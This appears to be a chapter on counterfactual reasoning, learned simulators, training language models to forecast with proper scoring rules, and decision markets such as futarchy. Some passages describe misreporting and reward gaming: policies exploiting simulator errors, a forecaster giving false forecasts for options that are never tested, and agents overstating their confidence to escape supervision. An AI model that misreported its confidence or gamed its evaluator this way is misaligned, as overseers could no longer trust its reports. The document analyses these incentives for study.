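A business may want to know what one particular customer would have done, rather than what customers do on average. A structural counterfactual tries to answer this with a model in which the outcome depends on the situation s, the action a and hidden circumstances u:

outcome = f(s, a, u).

Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining the counterfactual as the outcome of a different action with the situation and hidden circumstances unchanged. Calculating it means inferring the hidden circumstances from what actually happened, then running the model again with those circumstances and a different action. A kiosk owner who ordered 30 sandwiches and sold 22 can infer that 22 people wanted one, change the order to 20,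 and recalculate the profit.

For a renewal, the hidden circumstance is how the customer would respond to each offer, and one observed response doesn't determine it. Here are two models of the same customers.

| Type of customer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Renews either way | 50% | 35% |
| Renews only with the discount | 20% | 35% |
| Renews only without the discount | 0% | 15% |
| Leaves either way | 30% | 15% |

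In both models, 70% of customers renew with the discount and 50% renew without it, so the models predict the same results for any experiment that offers the discount to some customers and not others, however large the experiment is.

If a customer got the discount and renewed, the chance that she would have renewed without it is 50/70, or 71%, under model A and 35/70, or 50%, under model B. If she got the discount and left, that chance is zero under model A and 15/30, or 50%, under model B. Model A assumes that a discount never causes a customer to leave, while model B assumes that whether a customer would renew with the discount is unrelated to whether she would renew without it. Either assumption might be reasonable, but we can't tell from the experiments which one is true.

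The disagreement matters less over many cases. Suppose training credits each offer with the actual result minus the estimated chance of renewal without the discount. Model A gives +0.29 when a customer renews and 0 when one leaves, while model B gives +0.50 and −0.50. Over all customers offered the discount, both average +0.20, the true average effect. For a single customer, the credit depends on which model the business chose.

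The same problem affects simulated people. Hut and Masoero's agents see both advertisements, so the simulation produces an effect for each agent. Real experiments can check only the average of those effects.

### Training finds the errors

A log can test a simulator's predictions only for actions that someone took. Training favors the actions with the highest predicted reward, and some predictions are high because they are wrong.

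Suppose an agent can choose among 100 replies, each of which would satisfy half of customers. A simulator estimates each reply's success rate with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the reply with the highest estimate will appear to satisfy about 75% of customers, because choosing the highest estimate means choosing the largest overestimate. With only ten replies, that figure would be about 65%.

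*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the danger in terms of rankings. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

simulated value of π > simulated value of π′, but real value of π < real value of π′.

The paper proves that if policies can change their rules from step to step, a simulator can avoid ranking a worse policy above a better one only if it ranks all policies in their true order or gives them all the same value. It proves a similar result for other large sets of policies. The theorem doesn't establish how serious the mistake will be, and the two policies could be almost equally good. But a learner that searches many policies is more likely to find a serious mistake if one exists.

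In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) shows a world model predicting that a robot will grasp an object when the real attempt fails, and points out that training can reward the policy for exploiting such errors. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a simulator of a four-legged robot using 200 seconds of recorded walking, during which the robot never fell. Singh trained new simulators on this recording and trained walking policies inside them. All of these policies fell or stood still when tested in a separate physics program. Singh also used data from the physics program to adjust the original simulator, which had produced successful walking policies. All 18 adjusted copies predicted better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

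These tests covered one robot and used no real hardware, but they show how a simulator can become less useful for training even as it becomes more accurate on recorded behavior. Recordings of successful walking also contain little information about how a robot falls. *WorldFailBench* (2026) likewise found substantial gaps in how well seven world models reproduced the ways robot policies fail.

### How to limit the damage

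Imperfect simulators can still be useful for training. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), agents trained in a language model's simulation of office software did better on one benchmark than agents trained in the real software, possibly because the simulation gave more consistent feedback. The survey also warns that simulated responses drift from reality as agents explore states the simulator hasn't learned about.

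Simulating only a few steps at a time reduces the risk of error. If each simulated step has a 1% chance of departing from reality, about 10% of ten-step simulations will go wrong, compared with 63% of hundred-step simulations. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which any misranking stays below a chosen size. But a short horizon won't help much when the important consequence arrives a year later.

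Another approach is to train an ensemble of models and penalize actions on which their predictions disagree. In Singh's tests, the amount of disagreement ranked the simulator's errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But only 4.6% of real outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when about 68% should have. Disagreement can therefore help training avoid the worst predictions, but it doesn't measure how large their errors are. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, which their disagreement would not reveal.

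A cautious objective assumes the worst wherever the data don't determine the outcome. Huang and colleagues give the example of an expert who takes a short path beside lava only when the wind is favorable. The log doesn't record the wind. Suppose the expert takes the short path on 60% of occasions, always safely, waits on 30%, and takes a longer, safe path on 10%. In the log, the short path looks completely safe. A worst-case estimate assumes that it would have been fatal on the other 40% of occasions, which lowers its estimated safety to 60%. But the same reasoning lowers the longer path's estimated safety to 10%, because the expert rarely took it, so the cautious learner still chooses the short path.

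Huang and colleagues therefore add the assumption that similar actions in similar situations have similar outcomes, and they use examples of failure to guide the pessimistic predictions. Their method raised success rates in simulated navigation and control tasks, but it depends on having relevant examples of failure and a sensible measure of similarity.

As with a backtest, the most direct way to check a simulator is a randomized trial in the real world. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as real runs do, and whether a policy can exploit the simulator's errors. The trial should include some policies trained in the simulator, because it may rank older policies correctly and still overrate the ones trained in it. A support business could give the new agent to a random 5% of customers, compare their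 results with everyone else's, and use the new records to correct the simulator before training again.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) also uses simulated answers, but to make a real experiment more precise. Researchers predict each participant's outcome and use the prediction to remove some of the variation between people. Random assignment prevents poor predictions from favoring either group. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is r, the variance can fall by a fraction of about r². At the digital twins' average correlation of 0.20, that is only 4%, so a study that needed 1,000 people would still need about 960.

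A startup with one launch can't run such a trial. If it launches, it can compare the result with what the simulator predicted for launching, but it can't check what the simulator predicted for waiting.

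## Why can forecasts be trained on events that happen once?

A startup can't repeat the launch of its only product, but anyone who forecast the result can still score their forecast. Suppose one analyst gave the product a 30% chance of selling 10,000 units in its first year and another gave it 60%. Once the sales figure is known, we can score both forecasts, as well as any other probability they might have given.

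Forecasts can be trained on events that happen once because a forecast doesn't normally affect the event. The outcome is exogenous, like the number of hungry customers at the kiosk. There are exceptions. For example, a respected economist who predicts a bank run might start one.

An event that happens only once can still be used for training because only the forecasting has to be repeatable. A language model can make several forecasts of the same event, each with its own reasoning, and the training program can score them all once the outcome is known. The group's average reward is the baseline, as it is when an agent makes several attempts to fix the same bug.

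### Four forecasts of one event

Let p be the probability that a model gives to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rewards are

Brier reward = −(p − y)²

log reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Researchers usually report the Brier score, which is the squared error without the minus sign, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Both rewards are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If the event's true probability is q, the expected Brier reward is

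−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The second term comes from chance, and no forecast can change it. The first term is zero only when p = q.

The log reward penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier reward does. If a model gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier reward is −0.98 and the log reward is −4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier reward is still about −1, but the log reward is −6.9.

Suppose a model makes four forecasts of an event whose true probability is 0.4. With the Brier reward, the group's average reward is −0.30 whether or not the event happens, and the advantages are as follows.

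| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.10 |

Whether or not the event happens, an extreme forecast gets the largest advantage. If it happens, training makes the correct forecast, 0.4, less likely. That forecast has the largest advantage only when we average over both outcomes, weighting the event happening at 40% and not happening at 60%.

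That lead is small compared with the chance variation in scores. On average, 0.4 beats 0.2 or 0.6 by 0.04 per event, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.20, so it takes about 100 such events for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. No election or product launch happens 100 times, so the model has to learn from 100 different events. This pooling works only if the model learns things that apply across events, such as how much to trust an early poll or how often companies miss announced deadlines.

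Making more forecasts of each event doesn't remove this luck, because they are all scored against the same outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, the blogger ivy0 advises against very large groups of forecasts, because one forecast will be 0% and another 100%, so one of them will always look perfect. ivy0 says this is mainly a problem with smaller models.

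### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 questions written by a language model. For each question, the model read news headlines from before the forecast date, gave a probability and received a Brier reward.

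They tested it on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215, and combining seven forecasts from the trained model gave 0.190. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the combined forecasts closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

Prediction markets have a limited supply of questions, but news archives can provide many more. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a program takes the news up to a cutoff date and writes questions about what might happen next. The model being trained sees only articles from before the cutoff. A separate model, called the resolver, reads later articles and decides what happened. Because the resolver never sees the forecasts, its mistakes add noise to the rewards, but the forecaster can't learn to exploit them.

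They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 of these questions, using the log reward and four forecasts per event. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The original score was barely better than always answering 50%. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model improved its score only to 0.239, so training did more than average out random variation in its answers.

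In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 questions and held out another 965 for testing. The table includes the calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. For example, if 60% of the events given a 70% chance happen, the error for that group is 0.10.

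| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| A rule most sensitive near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so someone who gave every event that probability would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat this score by 0.018 and the best trained models beat it by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the lead.

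All five rules give the best expected score to the true probabilities, but they can still produce different forecasters when training is limited. The main comparison used only one training run per reward. When the team repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance depended on the seed, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is better. Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, reports in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) that training was more stable with the Brier reward, possibly because that reward is bounded.

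### Replacing probabilities with coin flips

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) examined how much a model loses by learning from outcomes instead of true probabilities. Nobody knows the true probability of most real events, so Levy created a substitute from school math problems with answers between 25 and 75.

In one version, Levy rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for getting close to the correct answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and used it to generate a random label. If the answer was 60, the label was 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. Like a forecaster, the model was therefore given outcomes but not their probabilities. A third version rewarded the model only for using the right format.

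The model's accuracy reached 0.75 when it was trained with the true answers as labels. With coin flips as labels, its accuracy averaged about 0.65 after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.025 between runs. Training with the format reward alone gave 0.675, so the coin flips usually left the model slightly less accurate than training with no information about the answers.

Levy also tried training models on the outcomes of real events, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy concluded that outcomes were too noisy for efficient training at this scale.

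The later successes with larger models and more questions suggest that this noise is manageable. In a note added in October 2026, Levy writes that the thesis's experiments also divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, and that this weakens its results on outcome-based training.

### How normalization causes overconfidence

GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation. This does no harm in the four-forecast example, because the standard deviation is the same whether or not the event happens. But Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it is harmful when the forecasts cluster on one side of 50%.

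Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, all four score fairly well and their Brier rewards are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.066. If it doesn't happen, 0.9 scores much worse than 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.194. Dividing the advantages by these standard deviations multiplies them by about 15 when the event happens but only by about 5 when it doesn't. As a result, the credit a confident forecast gets for being right is scaled up about three times as much as the penalty it gets for being wrong.

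| Forecast | Expected advantage without division | Expected advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.57 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.27 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.33 |

Training now favors 0.9, as if the true probability were about 0.87. As the model's forecasts rise, the difference between the two standard deviations grows, which pushes the forecasts up further. More data doesn't help, because the error is in the average, not the noise.

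Bereket and Leskovec tested this on simulated questions with known probabilities, using the log reward. With division, the model learned to answer 1% whenever the true probability was below 50% and 99% whenever it was above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it.

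If we count a forecast as correct whenever it was on the right side of 50%, the two versions of the language model were almost equally accurate, at 67% with division and 68% without. A developer who checked only this accuracy would miss the problem.

The same thing happened on Polymarket questions. In the 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with only 7.9% without it. Removing the division also made some answers turn into gibberish or switch between English and Chinese, which the researchers dealt with by penalizing such text.

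Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. They proved that, with large groups, division makes training aim at the wrong probabilities unless the model's rewards are equally spread out for every possible outcome. With several options, the forecasts can become either too cautious or too confident. In their training runs, the forecasts became too confident and the scores got steadily worse, although the model picked the right answer about as often as before.

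This fault may explain part of Levy's coin-flip result. It would push a correct answer of 60 toward 100, which Levy's accuracy measure would count as wrong. It less clearly explains why models would always answer 50%.

### Market prices as labels

A prediction market can supply a less noisy label. A Polymarket share pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. If the reward depends on how close a forecast is to that price, a forecast of 40% always scores higher than one of 20% or 80%. Training also doesn't have to wait for the event.

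But a model that learns from prices also learns the market's mistakes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that prices make better labels when there are few similar events and outcomes make better labels when there are many. Suppose traders overestimate a certain kind of event by 5 percentage points, and each event has a true probability of 40%. A single outcome can only be 0% or 100%, so it is typically off by 49 points, and the price is a far better guide. The average of about 100 outcomes is typically off by only 5 points. With more events, outcomes become the better guide, because the error in their average keeps shrinking while the average price stays 5 points too high.

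After the failure with outcomes, Levy trained on prices from the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, which worked much better. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and all of them came closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when given the same short news summaries. But Levy measured success by agreement with market prices, which doesn't show how well the models would have predicted the events themselves, especially where the market was wrong.

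The blog post by ivy0 describes the opposite switch, from training on prices to training on outcomes. Training on prices quickly improved performance on heavily traded questions but generalized poorly to other types. ivy0 suspects that the models learned to look for forecasts other people had published online, which doesn't help with questions that attract little attention.

Some methods use both labels. Lee and colleagues describe one that counts a forecast as correct if it lies between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would count. This limits the influence of luck but still uses the outcome to correct the market price a little.

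### Teaching a model to find the evidence

Poor information limits even a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Mantic trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with and without research collected by other AI agents, and scored it on a scale where always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. When the model had the research and some tools for building probability distributions, training on about 10,000 questions raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. When it had neither, training added only about 3 points.

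Newer systems learn to do the research themselves. Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet searches a news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before giving its forecast. It also forecasts each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, each scored against the eventual outcome.

Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so it can't be compared with the scores above. Giving every answer an equal chance scored 0.771 on their test. The untrained model scored 0.731. Training on one date per event lowered this to 0.668, and training on several dates lowered it to 0.626. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

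However, forecasting the same event on more dates doesn't add new outcomes. If an unexpected candidate wins an election, the result counts against every sensible forecast made before it, so AlphaBet's 3,965 tasks still depend on only 1,028 chance outcomes.

Ye and colleagues also found that most of the gain from training came from turning evidence into better probabilities, rather than from finding better evidence. When the trained model, AlphaBet, and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet's score was about 0.06 better. When the same model read the articles each had found, AlphaBet's articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

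Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model to search the web and tested it on 265 Polymarket questions where the price had been between 10% and 90%. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it learned to make fewer searches. Without access to market prices, it scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other models. The market scored 0.189. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, so none of these models beat a constant guess on these hard questions.

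When the models could see the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. The result without prices is more relevant to a company that needs a forecast about its own product, because no market exists for it.

### Leaked answers

Training on past events avoids months of waiting for outcomes, but the model may already have seen the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose original training data include later news may have memorized the answer. Lee and colleagues point out that such questions are bad for training as well as testing, because a model that has memorized the result can answer correctly without searching or reasoning. Most of the projects above therefore use events that happened after the model's training data ended.

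Telling a model to ignore information from after a cutoff date isn't enough. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify whether information they have learned dates from before or after the cutoff.

Searching the web creates further leaks, because pages often have wrong dates or later updates. In *TEMPO* (2026), the model that predicted salaries most accurately used a date-filtered search, but that search had returned details of contracts published after the cutoff. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed its filters and found that 137 still contained facts from after the cutoff. If those 137 were spread at random, a forecaster reading 20 results would see at least one late fact about 24% of the time, although not every late fact reveals the answer.

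The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose the question is whether a company will release a product by 2030, and the answer is already known in 2025. That answer is probably yes, because a no would usually have to wait until 2030. A model could learn to predict yes for questions with distant deadlines without using any information about the product. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose original closing dates had passed.

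When the label is a market price, the price can leak too. Levy found the exact price or a figure close to it in 8 of 1,024 news summaries, too few to account for the models' lead over Claude.

### Good forecasts for bad reasons

Even without a leak, training on outcomes can reward bad reasoning, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its probability. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 95% chance of winning because she has a catchy slogan. If she wins, that argument earns the same reward as a careful reading of the polls that led to the same probability. Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model for a single outcome can encourage it to produce reasons that fit the known result, rather than beliefs supported by the evidence available at the time.

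With enough different events, arguments that don't predict anything should lose their advantage. Repeating the same events makes the problem worse, because training rewards the same lucky arguments each time. In their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues showed each question to the model only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting, with the model in effect memorizing the outcomes.

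Bereket and Leskovec add that even well-calibrated forecasts don't necessarily come from rigorous reasoning about uncertainty. The outcome can be used to score only the final number, so to reward the reasoning directly, someone has to judge it, for example with a rubric.

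## Does rewarding good forecasts teach good decisions?

Suppose a business trains a model to forecast renewals very well. For one customer, the model correctly gives a 70% chance of renewing with a £30 discount and a 50% chance without one. A renewal at full price is worth £100, so offering the discount brings in an average of 0.7 × £70 = £49, while offering none brings in 0.5 × £100 = £50. The discount raises the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points but brings in £1 less on average. The business did not ask for a forecast for a £10 discount, which would bring in 0.6 × £90 = £54 on average if it persuaded 60% of such customers to renew.

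To decide well, the business needs a forecast for each option, a value for each result, and someone to think of the options. A forecasting reward trains only the forecasts, and it doesn't give extra weight to accuracy where an error would change the decision. Here the £30 discount is worth offering only if more than 50/70, or about 71.4%, of such customers would renew with it. Forecasts of 71% and 72% lead to opposite decisions although their Brier rewards barely differ, while forecasts of 72% and 95% lead to the same decision.

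### Two forecasts, one score

Deciding whether to offer a discount requires two conditional forecasts, one for each option. The business can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. If it always offers the discount, a model that predicts 70% with the discount and 50% without it earns the same reward as one that predicts 70% with it and 95% without.

The problem gets worse if the forecasts also determine the offer. Suppose another customer has a 50% chance of renewing with a discount and a 5% chance without one, and the business picks whichever offer has the higher forecast.

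| | Forecast with discount | Forecast without | Offer made | True chance of renewal | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 5% | Discount | 50% | −0.25 |
| Misreported | 4% | 5% | None | 5% | −0.05 |

The false forecast doesn't lower the model's score, because the business never makes the offer that would show it was wrong. The model is also scored on an easy case instead of an uncertain one. This can happen without the model intending it, because training favors whichever forecasts have scored higher.

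*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes the same problem in a market. A manager will hire whichever of two developers is forecast to be more likely to finish a project on time. The market forecast is 60% for A and 80% for B, and experts are paid for improving the forecasts. One expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because B's forecast was already right. If she reports 70% for A but less than 70% for B, the manager hires A and she expects to profit from correcting A's forecast. With the Brier reward, her expected gain is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, while the project's chance of finishing on time falls by 10 points.

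*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyzes a similar incentive that AI agents face when people let them work unsupervised only if they report high confidence. Suppose the threshold is 80% and an agent's true chance of success is 70%. Reporting 80% lowers its expected Brier reward by only 0.01, and it may gain much more from being allowed to do the task.

### Paying for honest advice

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalized this problem in 2010. According to Chen and colleagues, they showed that a decision-maker who always picks the best-looking option can pay a single expert to reveal honestly which option that is. But they showed that no scoring rule makes experts forecast honestly in a market where decisions are made this way.

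Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen. If the decision-maker takes option a with probability d_a, the expert receives

score = (1 / d_a) × (ordinary proper score for the forecast about a).

Inverse-propensity weighting applies the same reweighting to logged decisions. In both cases, the probabilities cancel, so the expert's expected pay is the sum of the ordinary scores for all the options, whichever one looks best. In the example above, suppose the business makes the better-looking offer 90% of the time and the other offer 10% of the time. An expert who forecasts honestly now earns −0.25 − 0.05 = −0.30 on average. Reporting the discount's chance as 4% instead of 50% adds a penalty of (0.50 − 0.04)² = 0.21, for a total of −0.51.

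They also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If an option has none, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same pay for any given report, so no payment rule can make both of them strictly prefer to report the truth. The decision-maker must therefore sometimes take an option that looks worse. Making this rarer makes the payments more extreme, because the score for an option with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. A startup with one product would have to accept some chance that a random draw commits it to launching against all advice.

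*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a proxy instead of the actual outcome, so that the decision-maker can always take the option that looks best. For example, a company choosing between two products could have experts forecast how a test panel will rate each one. Because the panel rates both products, every forecast can be scored whichever one the company launches. The quality of the decision depends on how well the panel's ratings predict each product's success.

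In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) study an expert who recommends an option and predicts its results, knowing that the decision-maker will follow the recommendation. They show that Brier scoring gives the expert a reason to recommend whichever option is easiest to predict. Under their version of the score, an honest expert gets 0.25 for recommending an excellent option with four equally likely outcomes, but 1 for recommending an option that is certain to end badly.

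Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project. In a simple version, the expert states an expected value m, the project produces a result y, and the reward is

m × y − m²/2.

The expert is in effect buying m shares that each pay y, at a price that rises with every share. If the true expected value is μ, the best report is m = μ, which earns μ²/2 on average. When values are positive, this amount increases with μ, so the expert also wants to recommend the best option. If a renewal counts as 1, recommending the discount in the example above would earn 0.125, and recommending no discount would earn about 0.001.

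Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme like this can reward honesty about which option is best and what it is worth, but not about anything else, such as how risky it is. For a machine learner, the shares amount to ordinary reinforcement learning on results, where luck affects the rewards. The shares also don't replace exploration, since an honest expert can still be wrong about an option that nobody tries.

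### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

In the earlier example where staff offered discounts mainly to annoyed customers, 66% of those who got an offer renewed, compared with 72% of the rest. A model whose only input is whether a customer got an offer gets the highest expected reward by forecasting exactly those figures, even though they make a helpful discount look harmful.

The forecasts correctly predict how often customers renew when staff choose to offer them a discount. To decide whether to make the offer, the business needs to know how often customers would renew if it made the offer regardless of whom staff would choose. Statisticians write the first probability as P(renew | offer) and the second as P(renew | do(offer)).

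Earlier decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this problem in bail decisions and in lending, where testing an algorithm on approved applicants gives a misleading estimate of its accuracy for all applicants.

Prediction markets have the same difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for letting markets guide decisions, a system he calls futarchy. For example, a company might open two markets on its future share price, one for the case where the board fires the chief executive and one for the case where it doesn't. The board would choose the option with the higher price, and all bets on the option not taken would be cancelled.

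The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that such prices are conditional forecasts, not causal ones. Traders may think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but also that the board would fire the current one only if it knew of serious trouble. The price conditional on firing would then be low even if firing would help.

Letting the market decide doesn't necessarily solve this. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). For each coin, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organizers flip the coin with the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other.

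Suppose coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails, and traders will find out which before trading ends. Someone who buys a B contract for x dollars receives $1 if B always lands heads. If it always lands tails, the price collapses, the organizers flip coin A instead, and the buyer gets a refund. The average profit is 0.59 × (1 − x), so buying makes sense at any price below $1, even though B is slightly less likely than A to land heads. Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a play-money betting site, and traders soon drove B's price up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

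Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias appears only when the decision uses information that arrives after traders set prices. In Bailey's market, the closing prices were a good guide, unlike the early ones. Someone who flips B only after learning that it always lands heads, and otherwise flips A, gets heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 84% of the time.

Hanson concedes that the trouble can last until the decision if nobody knows when it will come. Suppose the decision and the news about coin B are equally likely to come first. With risk-neutral traders, the fair price U for coin B then solves

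½ (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0,

which gives about 74 cents. If coin A landed heads 70% of the time, the market would still choose B whenever the decision came first, and lose 11 points. Hanson's advice is to announce the timing, let people with inside information trade, and split an open-ended decision into a series of decisions that each include waiting as an option. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would have approved. He noted that this corrects the estimates for rejection but not those for approval.

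*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that markets can create the bias by themselves. Suppose someone proposes a huge bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. It would waste half a billion dollars, but traders might expect the market to approve it only when the economy is strong. The price conditional on approval would then be high, so the market would approve the bull.

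This can happen only if traders learn something new from the approval. Just before the market closes, they can see which option is ahead, so its approval is not much of a surprise, which favors Hanson's advice. But traders also have little reason to correct the price of the losing option, because they only get their money back unless they move the price far enough for that option to win.

The essay also argues against randomization. If the market settles bets only when a coin flip makes the decision, prices should in theory reflect causal effects, but manipulating them becomes cheap. If a coin flip decides 1% of cases and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest, a contractor that props up its own price would win the contract about 79% of the time and lose its bets only 0.5% of the time. It could afford to risk nearly 160 times the contract's value.

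Both sides agree that conditional prices can differ from causal effects. They disagree about how often an institution can prevent this, and there's little evidence from real decisions. The essay's main example is an internal market at Ford, where traders were too optimistic about car features with low and intermediate prices. But Ford may have refunded bets on features it never showed to customers, so the result is hard to interpret.

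### Forecasts that change the event

Some forecasts change the probability of the event they predict. Suppose a respected economist publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react so that the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is 50%, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, but its expected Brier reward is −0.25, the worst available. Announcing 0% leaves a 10% chance of a run and announcing 100% leads to a 90% chance, yet both have an expected reward of −0.10. The reward therefore favors extreme forecasts and gives the economist no reason to prefer the one that calms depositors over the one that probably causes a run.

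Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast affects the decision and the decision changes the outcome. Suppose a customer has a 60% chance of leaving, which a discount would cut to 30%, and the business offers the discount if the forecast is 50% or higher. Any forecast of at least 50% triggers the discount and lowers the chance to 30%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 60%. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the discount makes accuracy possible, but it brings back the problem of scoring the forecast for the option the business didn't choose.

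During training, developers can avoid this influence by keeping forecasts private until the event is over. In use, however, forecasts are usually meant to influence someone. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests having several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. With two forecasters, each would receive its own score minus the other's. If both forecast equally well, each gets zero whether the event was easy or hard to predict, so neither gains by steering toward an easy one. The paper proves that under a suitable decision rule, the decision-maker ends up with its best option in every equilibrium. In practice, two copies of one model might share a mistaken belief, and they would learn nothing from it because the difference in their scores would be zero.

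### Early signs of slow results

Even the forecast for the chosen option may take years to score. A business that wants to know whether a discount keeps customers for three years may prefer to train on what it can see after three months. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang developed a method for this called the surrogate index. They first use older records to predict the final outcome from several early measures. Then they apply that prediction to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for the two groups:

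estimated effect = average predicted outcome with the action − average predicted outcome without it.

In a test on a job-training program in California, six quarters of employment records were enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

The method assumes that the action affects the final outcome only through the early measures, and that those measures predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old records. Suppose that in years without discounts, 80% of customers who renewed once were still there three years later, and none of those who left came back. If 70% renew with a discount and 50% without, the index predicts that 56% will stay with the discount and 40% without, an effect of 16 points. But suppose the extra 20% renewed only because of the discount, and a tenth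 of them stay. Then 42% stay with the discount and 40% without, so the true effect is 2 points.

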